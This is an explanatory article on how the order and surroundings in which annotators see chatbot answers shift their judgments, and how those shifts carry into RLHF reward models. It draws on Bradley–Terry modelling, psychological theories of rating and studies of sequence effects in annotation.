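# Comparison-set effects in the human feedback used to train reward models

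## What is a comparison-set effect, and how does human feedback become a reward score?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgments of the systems' answers. People cannot judge every answer a system produces during training, so developers collect a limited number of judgments and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives any answer to a prompt a single score. Training then uses these scores in place of human judgments.

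People usually judge an answer next to or after other answers, and with some idea of what a good one looks like. Those other answers and that idea make up the answer's comparison set. A comparison-set effect occurs when changing the comparison set changes how people judge the same answer. For example, an annotator (anyone who supplies judgments, paid or not) might rate a plain, correct answer 70 out of 100 beside a wrong one and 55 beside a brilliant one, but the reward model can give that answer only one score.

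### One prompt from start to finish

A participant in PRISM, a public collection of human feedback, asked several chatbots whether they knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source because political positions can change. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses this case as its running example.

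The prompt and the two answers become one record: $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one. Developers gather thousands of such records. They then take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a small layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. Training adjusts the network until preferred answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. Last comes the chatbot itself. It generates fresh answers to many prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. For a chatbot $\pi$ the usual objective is

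$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where the second term penalises drift away from the starting version $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets how heavy the penalty is.

PRISM's screen showed up to four answers, each with its own slider, but the preference pair keeps only two of them and which one was rated higher. If a third answer made GPT-4's answer look better or worse, the reward model receives no information about the third one.

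### How people give their judgments

The simplest format is a rating, a score for one answer on a fixed scale. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how annotators for the chip company NVIDIA scored answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and several other qualities. A reward model can train on these ratings directly by regression. It predicts the rating, and training reduces the squared error. Even in this format, the annotators saw two answers to the same prompt, so they did not rate each answer in isolation.

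More often annotators choose between two responses, and some studies also ask how strong the preference is. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators judged more than 40,000 pairs on a six-point scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could not choose a tie, but they could opt out when neither response was valid. Three to five people judged each pair, and the team averaged the three judgments that agreed most and rounded the result. Some pairs came out tied because annotators disagreed, and the team left these out of reward-model training. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle.

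Much of this detail disappears before training. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that the most common practice is to reduce degrees of preference to "chosen" and "rejected". Meta used the degree of preference as a margin in training Llama 2 but dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

Ranking several answers at once was mainly an earlier form of the method. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36. The pairs from one ranking are far from independent, since one person produced them all at once. When the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single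 pass through the data. They fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as one training example.

Asking people to pick the best of several answers takes less work than asking them to rank them all. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) built the Community Alignment dataset this way in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, with four answers per menu and more than 233,000 comparisons from five countries. Each choice can be expanded into three pairs, which match the winner against each of the other answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) turned 3,144 choices from the dataset into 9,432 pairs in one analysis. These pairs have the same form as pairs from two-answer screens, although the people choosing saw all four answers together.

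*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, saw up to four answers from different models on the same screen, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number from participants, because seeing it could anchor their later ratings. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation. From the second turn, participants rated two answers at a time, both sampled from that model, and the scores were closer together than in the first turn. The team chose sliders partly because ratings can always be converted into a ranking, but not the reverse.

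Pairwise choice remains the standard in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, attributes this to its simplicity and its fit with probabilistic models of choice. The largest public stream of such choices comes from Arena, a website where users type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, for a tie, or for "both bad". LMArena (2025), the organisation behind it, released 140,000 conversations collected between April and July 2025. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 6,858 votes on AI-built websites from the same platform and removed the ties. "Both bad" votes are awkward to handle because the voter is judging each answer against some outside standard, not comparing the two. AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a repackaging of the 2025 release, codes them as 0, the same value as a loss.

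Many developers collect no judgments of their own. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, used an existing open reward model to generate every reward. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that the balance of human and AI judgments used to train the leading models is unknown. A team that borrows a reward model inherits the effects of whatever screens, orders and guidelines were used to collect its training judgments, usually without being able to look them up.

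### From choices to scores

The standard bridge from pairwise choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score and sets the probability that answer A beats answer B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Put differently, the log-odds that A wins equal the gap between the scores. To fit a reward model, developers minimise the average over all recorded pairs of

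$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the model's probability that an annotator chooses A is about 0.73. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31 and training pushes the two scores apart a little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction, nearly three times as hard. Suppose instead that 100 annotators see this pair and 75 choose A. The average loss is lowest when the model's probability is 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

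The gap therefore depends on how consistently people choose as well as on how much better A is. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) represent this consistency with a coefficient $\beta$ that multiplies the gap and determines how steeply the odds rise with the difference in score. The standard model sets $\beta$ to 1, so the same pair of answers gets a smaller gap from erratic annotators than from consistent ones. Data on choices alone is not enough to separate $\beta$ from the scale of the scores.

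The choices also don't determine where zero falls on the score scale. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same choice probability and the same loss as scores of 2 and 1. Because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, the scores for each prompt can be shifted by a different constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that these shifts don't change any of the choice probabilities. An answer about South Africa that scores 4 is therefore not necessarily better at its task than a poem that scores 1. The InstructGPT team shifted all scores so that human-written answers averaged zero, but they used one constant for the whole model, which doesn't determine the separate constant for each prompt.

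In reinforcement learning, a constant that depends only on the prompt does not change which behavior maximizes the objective, because it adds the same amount whatever the chatbot does. Some algorithms also cancel the constant explicitly. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a training report from NVIDIA, describes an algorithm that subtracts the mean score of a group of answers to the same prompt before using the scores. The constant causes problems when someone compares scores between prompts, for instance by discarding every answer below a fixed threshold.

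### Odds that ignore the rest of the menu

The Bradley–Terry model extends to a menu $M$ of any size:

$$P(A \text{ from } M) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{\sum_{k \in M} e^{r_k}}.$$

Dividing the probability of choosing A by that of choosing B cancels the sum, leaving odds of $e^{r_A - r_B}$ whatever the other options are. This is Luce's axiom, also called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Kaufmann and colleagues state it too strongly, saying that other options don't affect the *probability* of a choice. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and a third answer as good as B is added, the probability of choosing A falls from 75% to 60%. The odds between A and B stay at 3 to 1, which is all the axiom requires.

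The score model also implies that the log-odds of A over C equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C, since $r_A - r_C = (r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C)$. If A beats B 75% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time, then A must beat C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. This rule lets a reward model rank answers that nobody compared directly. It also assumes that people's choices follow the same rule, and Kaufmann and colleagues caution that human choices are probably not coherent enough to satisfy Luce's axiom in full.

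### What belongs to the comparison set

The most visible part is the menu, the answers shown on the same screen. Arena shows two answers, Community Alignment shows four, and PRISM shows four at first and two afterwards. The menu's effect is hard to study from existing data. PRISM's later ratings are less spread out, but the two later answers come from one model, so they resemble each other more than the first four, which come from four models. The spread would therefore shrink even if every participant rated each answer exactly as they would have rated it alone.

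The comparison set also includes items the annotator saw earlier. Annotators work through items in batches, and Kaufmann and colleagues list anchoring on previously seen items among the known effects of order. On Arena, a user can cast many votes in one sitting. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the longest sitting had 118. When a user votes and then asks a follow-up question, the site gives the next two models the winning answer as context. The earlier answer can therefore affect both what those models write and how the user reads it.

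Judgments also depend on standards, meaning the guidelines, worked examples and training that define "good" or "much better" for annotators. Wang and colleagues found a possible sign of this in HelpSteer3-Preference. In the three parts supplied by one vendor, judgments clustered around "better" for one response or the other. In the multilingual part, supplied by another vendor, they clustered around a tie. The team suspects that the first vendor had trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. But the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, with less difference between the answers, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

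An absolute rating also has a comparison set. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that absolute feedback generally depends on an implicit baseline, while in a pairwise choice the baseline is explicit and easier to control. If an earlier item lowers an annotator's ratings of two responses by ten points each, their order stays the same, but the shift carries over to a reward model fitted to the ratings.

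### Changed judgments and changed mixtures

A comparison set can change a reward score by changing how people judge the responses in it. An annotator might rate a response 55 instead of 70 because of the other responses shown with it, or choose B over A only when C is also shown. The reward model is then trained on a different label. A comparison-set effect, in the strict sense, is this kind of change in human judgment.

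The fitted score can also change when people's judgments stay the same but the mix of pairs in the data changes. In the earlier chain, A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time. Suppose people prefer A to C only 80% of the time, instead of the 90% that the additive rule predicts. No set of three scores fits all three rates. If the data consist almost entirely of A–B and B–C pairs, the fit puts A about 1.10 above B. If A–C pairs dominate, the fit has to match the 80% rate, and the gap between A and B shrinks to about 0.69. If the choices had followed the additive rule, the mix would have affected only the precision of the scores, not the values they settle on.

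In the extreme case, a comparison set leaves out a kind of answer entirely. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from each of 21 models and found that, averaged over the models, 85% of the sets contained no answer expressing traditional values, and 70% contained none expressing what World Values Survey researchers call survival values. Many people in their five-country survey preferred such answers when offered them. When the team prompted a model to write four deliberately different answers, the share of sets with a traditional option rose from an average of 15% to 60%. Existing preferences for such answers could then be learned because more sets included them.

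Separating the two matters in practice because better instructions to annotators might correct a changed judgment but cannot correct a changed mix. The two look alike in the finished reward model, which takes only a prompt and one answer as input, not the menu, the earlier items or the standards the annotator used. Generative reward models, which are language models that judge in words, are a partial exception because, as Lambert describes them, they read two answers together. But even in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, the training algorithm receives one aggregated score per answer. If an answer received different ratings in different surroundings, a regression model's best single prediction is the mean of those ratings, weighted by how often each set of surroundings occurred. A Bradley–Terry model, which learns from comparisons but scores each answer alone, reaches a similar compromise.

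## Why would a person's judgment depend on what else they have seen?

Psychologists have mostly studied this with simpler things than chatbot answers, such as the sweetness of a drink, the size of a wage or the color of a dot. A person who rates sweetness from 1 to 7 has no natural unit, so the other drinks are the obvious guide to what deserves a 7. Two theories express this idea mathematically. Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, from 1965, describes how people place things on a rating scale. Decision by sampling, which Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed in 2006, describes how people come to value things at all. The two theories often predict similar ratings, but they differ on whether the ratings reflect anything stable that a reward model could recover.

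### Range-frequency theory

Take an annotator who reads $n$ answers, numbered from worst to best. Let $q_i$ stand for the quality of answer $i$, taken on its own. Each answer then has two positions in the batch:

$$R_i = \frac{q_i - q_1}{q_n - q_1}, \qquad F_i = \frac{i-1}{n-1}.$$

$R_i$ is how far the answer lies along the stretch from the worst answer to the best. $F_i$ is the share of the other answers that it outranks. The predicted judgment is a weighted average of the two,

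$$J_i = w R_i + (1-w) F_i,$$

with $w$ between 0 and 1. *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?*, which applies the theory to students' satisfaction, treats this average as the subjective magnitude itself. On that reading the other answers change how good an answer seems, and not just the number it gets. As *Being paid relatively well most of the time* explains, only the range matters when $w = 1$ and only the rank matters when $w = 0$. The formula is a compromise between two sensible habits. An annotator who stretches the scale to fit the worst and best answers produces $R$, and one who uses every part of the scale equally often produces $F$.

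Here are two batches that both contain an answer of quality 60, with $w$ set to 0.5 and $J$ converted to a 1–7 scale.

| Batch | Quality | Range position $R$ | Rank position $F$ | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| First | 30 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 2.2 |
| First | 40 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 3.4 |
| First | **60** | 0.57 | 0.75 | **5.0** |
| First | 90 | 1 | 1 | 7.0 |
| Second | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
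| Second | **60** | 0.25 | 0.25 | **2.5** |
| Second | 80 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 4.8 |
| Second | 85 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 5.9 |
| Second | 90 | 1 | 1 | 7.0 |

In the first batch, the answer at 60 is 40 points above the bottom of a 70-point range, so its position in the range is 0.57. It outranks three of the other four answers, so its position in the ranking is 0.75. The average of the two is 0.66, which is 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. In the second batch, both positions are 0.25, and the same answer gets 2.5.

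The ratings also fail to capture most of the difference in average quality between the batches. Average quality is 48 in the first and 73 in the second, but the average rating rises only from 3.7 to 4.2. An annotator who mapped 0–100 linearly onto 1–7 would have given average ratings of 3.9 and 5.4.

### Decision by sampling

Decision by sampling uses no distances between items, only comparisons. Stewart (2009), in *Decision by Sampling*, builds a value out of three abilities: calling up a small sample of other items, telling which of two items is larger, and keeping count. Part of the motivation comes from laboratory work on perception, where people are good at saying which of two stimuli is larger and bad at estimating the size of either one alone. Suppose someone weighs up a gain of £12 with £1, £5, £33, £45 and £82 in mind. The £12 beats two of the five, so its value is 2/5. In general,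 Stewart, Reimers and Harris (2015), in *On the Origin of Utility, Weighting, and Discounting Functions*, write the value of $x$ against a sample $Y$ of $n$ items as

$$s(x, Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y \in Y} c(x,y),$$

where $c(x,y)$ is 1 if $x$ compares favorably with $y$ and 0 if it does not.

If the annotator has only the current batch in mind, the answer of quality 60 has a value of 0.75 in the first batch and 0.25 in the second, which are its rank positions in the table. But the sample also draws on long-term memory. Suppose the annotator remembers four older answers of quality 10, 35, 55 and 80. The answer of quality 60 is better than three of them, so its value stays at 6/8 = 0.75 in the first batch and rises to 4/8 = 0.50 in the second. The memories halve the difference between the batches, from 0.50 to 0.25. If the theory is right and the older examples do come to mind, the judgments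 of an experienced annotator with a large, steady stock of examples should therefore shift less than a newcomer's.

Decision by sampling and range-frequency theory predict different results if the best answer in the first batch is a 65 instead of a 90. The 60 still beats three of the other four answers, so its value under decision by sampling stays at 0.75. Under range-frequency theory, its rating rises from 5.0 to 5.9 because it is now near the top of a much narrower range.

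Decision by sampling ranks each attribute of an option separately, so changing the sample can reverse a choice between two options. Stewart and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Stewart in which people chose between a 40% chance of 75 points and a 30% chance of 100 points. People preferred the 40% chance if their previous choices had used probabilities packed between 30% and 40%, as though the gap in probability were large. They preferred the 30% chance of 100 points if their previous choices had used amounts packed between 75 and 100 points. For chatbot answers, the equivalent might be a trade-off between accuracy and brevity. An annotator who had just read many answers of middling length, but few of middling accuracy, would give more weight to the difference in length.

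### Contrast, assimilation and anchoring

In the two-batch example, an item's rating falls when the items around it are good and rises when they are poor. Psychologists call this effect contrast. In *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency*, people estimated proportions they saw on a screen, and overestimated more when the proportions in the set were generally lower. Harry Helson's older adaptation-level theory also predicts contrast, because it assumes that people judge each item against a running average of what they have got used to.

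Assimilation shifts judgments in the opposite direction, towards the surrounding items. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* reviews many perceptual tasks, including judgments of line length, size, timing and hue, in which responses drift towards the middle of the set. The usual Bayesian explanation is that when observers can't perceive an item clearly, they combine what they perceive with what they have come to expect. Suppose an annotator gives 80% of the weight to their own reading of an answer and 20% to the average quality of the batch. The answer of quality 60 then seems like a 57.6 in the first batch and a 62.6 in the second, so the better batch now raises its perceived quality.

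The likely direction of the effect depends on what the annotator is unsure about. If they can see how good an answer is but don't know what a 5 means, the other answers help define the scale, and the rating should move away from them (contrast). If they understand the scale but can't assess the answer, perhaps because it concerns a point of foreign tax law, the other answers are a clue to its quality, and the rating is more likely to move toward them (assimilation). Both can happen in one judgment and partly cancel, so a small net shift doesn't prove that the annotator ignored the other answers.

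Anchoring occurs when a particular value or example influences a judgment by serving as a starting point or standard. In the classic version, anchoring and adjustment, a person starts from a number and adjusts too little, so the judgment ends up too close to that number. The PRISM team hid numerical scores from participants because of this concern. Chater, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic biases meet the Bayesian brain*, suggest that anchoring may arise because the brain approximates probabilities by drawing samples from memory or mental simulation. A high number seen just before a rating would tend to raise it, but a superb example answer can have the opposite effect. If the guidelines show such an answer and label it 7, they extend the top of the range, and range-frequency theory predicts that ordinary answers will get lower ratings. How much either kind of anchor affects real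 annotators has to be measured.

### What is left for a reward model to recover

Both theories predict that an annotator will rate the answers within a batch in the correct order, provided that the annotator judges a single overall quality and compares every answer with the same items. This is because a better answer never has a lower range position or a lower rank. Under decision by sampling, the order can be wrong if the annotator recalls different items for each answer, and two answers tie if no remembered item falls between them. Apart from these exceptions, when two ratings from one batch are turned into a preference pair, the better answer is the preferred one.

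Ratings from different batches do not have this property. In the table, the answer of quality 80 gets 4.8 in the second batch, while the answer of quality 60 gets 5.0 in the first. Decision by sampling gives a wider reversal, with 0.50 for the better answer and 0.75 for the worse one. A developer who pools the raw ratings and fits a reward model by regression would train it to score the worse answer higher. Collecting more ratings of the same answers in the same batches would only reinforce this error.

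If range-frequency theory is right, the mistake is repairable in principle, because the quality $q$ that enters the formula is the same in both batches and only the judgment built from it has moved. Suppose the developer knows that $w$ is 0.5 and the ratings contain no noise. Removing the rank part from each judgment leaves the range positions. The two batches share the answers of quality 60 and 90, which lie at 0.571 and 1 in the first range and at 0.25 and 1 in the second. Those two matches fix the conversion:

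$$R_{\text{first}} = 0.429 + 0.571\, R_{\text{second}}.$$

The answer of quality 80 is at 0.75 in the second range, which converts to 0.857, its correct position in the first batch's range from 20 to 90. Two shared answers were enough to put all the answers on one scale. This is the best case, because real ratings are noisy and the developer doesn't know $w$. Without shared answers, the conversion fails even in the best case, because a poor batch and an excellent one with the same spacing produce identical ratings.

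Under decision by sampling, there is no hidden score of 60 to recover. The annotator can still consistently say which of two amounts or qualities is greater, but an answer's value exists only relative to a sample. A developer could choose a fixed population of answers and define the reward as the share of that population an answer beats. This is the Borda count, which ranks options by their average rate of winning. The resulting score is usable, but the size of the gaps between scores depends on which population the developer chose. When answers have several attributes, even their order may depend on that choice.

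Stewart and colleagues allow that people may have some stable mapping from objective to subjective value, but say it must be quite malleable. Other evidence suggests that the underlying impression changes, not only the report of it. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, people rated how similar colors looked without naming any category, and the perceived similarities changed when 90% of the colors came from one side of the category boundary. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* found that remembered values depended on how densely other values were packed around them. The results fitted a rival account, the comparison-induced distortion model, in which comparing items distorts the memory of them. If quality judgments behave like this, removing a scale effect from the ratings would leave some of the distortion.

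### How well the theories hold up

The experiments behind both theories use numbers, colors, payments and gambles, so applying the theories to long written answers is an extrapolation. Range-frequency theory is well supported for the kinds of judgment it has been tested on. *Being paid relatively well most of the time* lists supporting studies on sweetness, tips, wages and judgments of personality, and it also tests whether rank alone can explain satisfaction with pay. The average rank in a batch of distinct payments is one half, whatever the amounts. If only rank mattered, people should be as satisfied on average with mostly high payments and a few low ones as with the reverse. People preferred mostly high payments, so the range must matter.

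The formula assumes that the annotator already knows the whole batch, but an annotator rating the first few answers hasn't seen the rest. In *Early impressions count*, Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026) asked 27 people to sort 30 numbers, shown one at a time, into five ordered categories. The average of the numbers in each category was generally similar after five, ten and thirty trials. People seem to settle on a scale quickly, and the first items they see help to set it. However, the display showed a running average and count for each category, which probably made it easier to stay consistent than when rating answers from memory.

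Such shifts can be hard to resist. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) made blue dots rare and found that participants began to call purple dots blue. When unethical requests became rare, participants began to judge innocuous ones unethical. Neither warning people about the effect nor paying them to resist it removed it. If the same happened to annotators who label harmful answers, they would get stricter as the chatbot improved, even if their guidelines stayed the same. Levari later argued, in *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (2022), that Parducci's theory accounts for the shift. Other explanations remain open, since the color-similarity experiments above also fitted criterion-setting theory, in which people keep adjusting the boundary between two categories.

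One famous demonstration is weaker evidence for this effect. Michael Birnbaum asked separate groups to rate the size of a single number, and people rated 9 as larger than 221. *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2019) traced the result to the 1–10 response scale and the wording of the task, not, as one would naturally assume, to 9 bringing small numbers to mind and 221 bringing three-digit ones. An odd rating therefore does not by itself show what the rater was comparing against.

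The case for decision by sampling began with its fit to everyday data. Stewart used about 320,000 payments into British bank accounts to approximate the gains people remember. Small payments are far more common than large ones, so adding £100 to a small amount moves it past many more remembered payments than adding £100 to a large one. The resulting curve of value against money had an exponent of 0.47, within the range of 0.43 to 0.54 that earlier studies had estimated. Field evidence is more mixed. Shoppers leaving a supermarket chose between lotteries as though they were comparing the prizes with what they had just spent, but a related experiment, in which people thought about their birthdays before choosing between sooner and later payments, failed to replicate in one attempt.

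Stewart and colleagues ran the most direct test, in which two groups of students chose between gambles. One group saw mostly small prizes (£10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500), and the other saw mostly large ones, with the spacing reversed. The team then fitted a utility curve, which assigns a subjective value to each sum of money, for each group. The curves bent in opposite directions, and £200 had a higher estimated value in the first group than £310 had in the second.

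*Re-examining how utility and weighting functions get their shapes*, by Alempaki, Canic and colleagues, including Stewart, reports 14 new experiments that replicated the finding but cast doubt on its explanation. The fitted curves bent in the same way, even in designs where decision by sampling predicts no bending. When the researchers compared the choices directly, without fitting a model, they found no sign of the effect. Their simulations suggest that the curves may have moved because the fitted model was slightly wrong, in different ways for different sets of gambles. A reward model is also a fitted model of choice, so it could go wrong in the same way even if no annotator's judgment changed.

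A similar dispute arose over loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, changed the range of gains and losses people saw and reported that the estimated weight on losses could vanish or flip. André and de Langhe (2021), in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart*, objected that the estimates came from different gambles in different conditions, and that the difference disappeared when they used only the gambles common to all conditions. In their reply, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021) conceded the point about the estimates but showed that people still accepted those common gambles at very different rates across conditions, in the direction that decision by sampling predicts.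 They also found the loss-aversion estimate so unreliable that, when fitted to two random halves of one dataset, it could place the same person among the most loss-averse in one half and the least in the other.

The judgments themselves did shift here, but that doesn't show that decision by sampling is the reason. Range-frequency theory also predicts the shift, because a gain of £10 is halfway up a range of £0–£20 but only a quarter of the way up a range of £0–£40, and if the amounts are evenly spaced, its rank changes by the same proportions. In their rejoinder, *How (Not) To Test Theory With Data*, André and de Langhe ask researchers to look for results that only the theory under test predicts, but such results are scarce. For example, *Context dependency in risky decision making* found equally large contrast effects whether people read about risks or learned them from experience, which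 fits both theories.

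## How far do earlier items and example answers move annotators' scores?

The best measurements of how much other items shift annotators' scores come from fields such as translation and speech synthesis, where researchers have long relied on human ratings. The reported shifts range from half a point on a 100-point scale to more than a point on a five-point scale. Much of that range depends on whether the researchers changed one neighboring item or the whole batch. Only one of these experiments used output from recent AI systems, and its participants rated translations rather than a chatbot's answers to users.

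### The item just before

The simplest test is whether a person's last score helps to predict the next one. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, ran this test on four existing datasets with the regression

$$Y_{i,t} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 G_t + \eta.$$

Here $Y_{i,t}$ is the score that annotator $i$ gives to item $t$, $G_t$ is an expert's judgment of the same item, and $\eta$ is noise. If annotators judge each item on its merits, $\beta_1$ is zero. A positive $\beta_1$ means that scores move towards the previous score, as assimilation or anchoring would predict. A negative $\beta_1$ fits either contrast or the gambler's fallacy, in which people who have just answered "true" feel that a "false" is due. For tasks with only two labels, the team used logistic regression, which predicts log-odds, and controlled for how often each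 worker answered "true" overall.

In the two binary tasks, the dependence on the previous answer was negative. Workers decided whether one sentence follows from another, in batches of 20, or which of two events happened first, in batches of 10. Among workers who matched the experts at least 60% of the time, $\beta_1$ was −0.169 for the sentence task and −0.567 for the event task. With the labels coded 0 and 1, a worker who has just answered "true" has lower odds of answering "true" again than one who has just answered "false", by 16% in the sentence task and 43% in the event task. When the analysis includes workers who gave every item the same label, the sentence coefficient shrinks to −0.102 and is not statistically significant, and the event coefficient has opposite signs in the paper's text and table.

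These numbers could reflect contrast, the gambler's fallacy or both. For someone who is guessing, the "fallacy" may be sensible. If a batch of ten contains exactly five true items, then once a true item has appeared first, only four of the remaining nine are true. The nearest equivalent in AI feedback is a yes/no label such as "harmful". If the same pattern held there, annotators would be more likely to pass a borderline answer just after marking another answer as harmful.

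Translation ratings moved the other way. Workers used a 0–100 slider to rate how well English machine translations of Spanish news, from 2013, captured the meaning of a human translation. At least 15 workers rated each of 12 batches of 100 items. After the team put every worker's scores on a common scale, $\beta_1$ was 0.030 for workers who passed a strict consistency check, 0.037 for moderately consistent ones, and 0.192 for workers whose scores were bad enough to reject. The rejected workers' scores also depended much less on the translation they were rating ($\beta_2$ was 0.256, against 0.741 for the good workers). Workers who don't read carefully may base their scores on the previous one instead.

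For the good workers, the dependence fell over the batch, from 0.044 in the first third to 0.032 in the middle third and 0.015 in the last. The rejected workers showed no such decline. Mathur and colleagues suggest that careful workers were still settling on a scale early in the batch. In the fourth dataset, where people rated news headlines for six emotions and for how positive they were, the dependence was −0.03 overall and disappeared among workers who agreed reasonably well with the experts. Six other ratings came between one anger rating and the next, which may have been enough to remove the dependence.

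Another comparison in the same data gives a larger effect than the small coefficient of 0.030 suggests. The team sorted translations by whether the previous one had scored in the bottom, middle or top third. Translations that followed one in the top third scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed one in the bottom third. A $\beta_1$ of 0.030 implies a gap of only about 0.07, because the average scores of the top and bottom thirds of a bell curve are about 2.2 standard deviations apart.

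The regression figure of 0.030 is probably too low. The translations had no expert scores, so the regression used the average of at least 15 good workers as its measure of true quality. Those workers had all seen the translations in the same order, so their average included part of the shift that the regression was meant to measure. The 0.18 gap is not adjusted for the quality of the current translation, and with only 12 fixed orders, some good translations will have followed other good ones by chance.

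The shared order also explains why adding workers did not solve the problem. The gap was 0.18 with one worker's score per translation, 0.14 with the average of five, 0.13 with ten and 0.12 with fifteen. As a hypothetical example, if a translation follows a terrible one, every worker might mark it 0.06 standard deviations too low, while also making individual errors with a standard deviation of 0.8. Averaging 15 workers would shrink the individual errors to about 0.21, and averaging 100 would shrink them to 0.08, but the 0.06 error would remain because every worker shares it. The part of the gap that did disappear may have come from workers' own lenient or strict spells, which differ from person to person. Giving each worker a separate random order would turn the shared error into noise that averaging can reduce.

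Mathur and colleagues do not expect the effect to change which translation system ranks first, because each system's translations appear at many random positions in the sequence. But the scores of individual translations remain biased, and reward models train on individual scores. Mathur and colleagues also point out that someone could deliberately inflate a system's score by always placing its translations right after good ones.

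The same drift shows up in a million film ratings from the website MovieLens. Yang, Zhang and Zhou (2012), in *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting*, found that users gave an average of 2.72 stars right after rating a widely disliked film and 4.16 after a widely loved one. Most of that difference arises because people who have just rated a bad film tend to rate another weak one next. Compared with each film's own average, the next rating was only 0.054 stars low after a disliked film and 0.033 high after a loved one. After adjustments for both the film and the user, more than 70% of users still had positively correlated successive ratings, against fewer than half when the researchers shuffled the order. But users chose their own order, so somebody who loves westerns and rates five in a row would produce the same pattern even if no rating influenced the next.

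Scoring the same item in different contexts gives a cleaner comparison. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, used data in which annotators scored the same translated sentence twice, once in its normal document and once after the preceding sentences had been deliberately damaged. Annotators tended to give slightly lower scores after the damaged sentences. The effect is in the same direction as in the 2013 translation data, but the lower scores aren't necessarily errors, because a sentence that fits its document well may be a worse translation when the sentences before it no longer make sense.

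### Working out the scale along the way

An annotator who starts a new task doesn't know how good or bad the later items will be. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, isolated this problem with a simple task. They recruited 240 online workers to judge five circles of different sizes, shown one at a time, and assigned two workers to each of the 120 possible orders. The workers placed each circle in one of ten bins, according to how it compared with the full set of five, and could not change earlier answers. The later a small circle appeared, the lower its average score. The largest circle's score rose with its position, though less steeply. Scores were bunched together at the start of the sequence, apparently because workers were saving the extreme bins for later circles.

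A formula describes this caution. If the current item ranks $r$-th from the bottom among the $t$ items seen so far, the rater gives it a score of $r/(t+1)$. The first item always gets 1/2. The second gets 1/3 if it is smaller than the first and 2/3 if it is larger. The researchers prove that this rule minimizes the expected squared error for a rater who considers every order equally likely, so the caution is reasonable given what the rater knows.

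The formula still produces wrong orderings. If five circles, numbered from 1 (smallest) to 5, are shown in the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 2, it gives the first circle 1/2 and the last one 2/6, although the last is larger. When 50 workers saw this sequence, 25 correctly remembered afterwards that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had given ratings that implied the opposite. Another 50 workers saw the sequence with those two circles swapped, so that the smallest came last, and 47 of them both remembered correctly which of the two was larger and rated accordingly.

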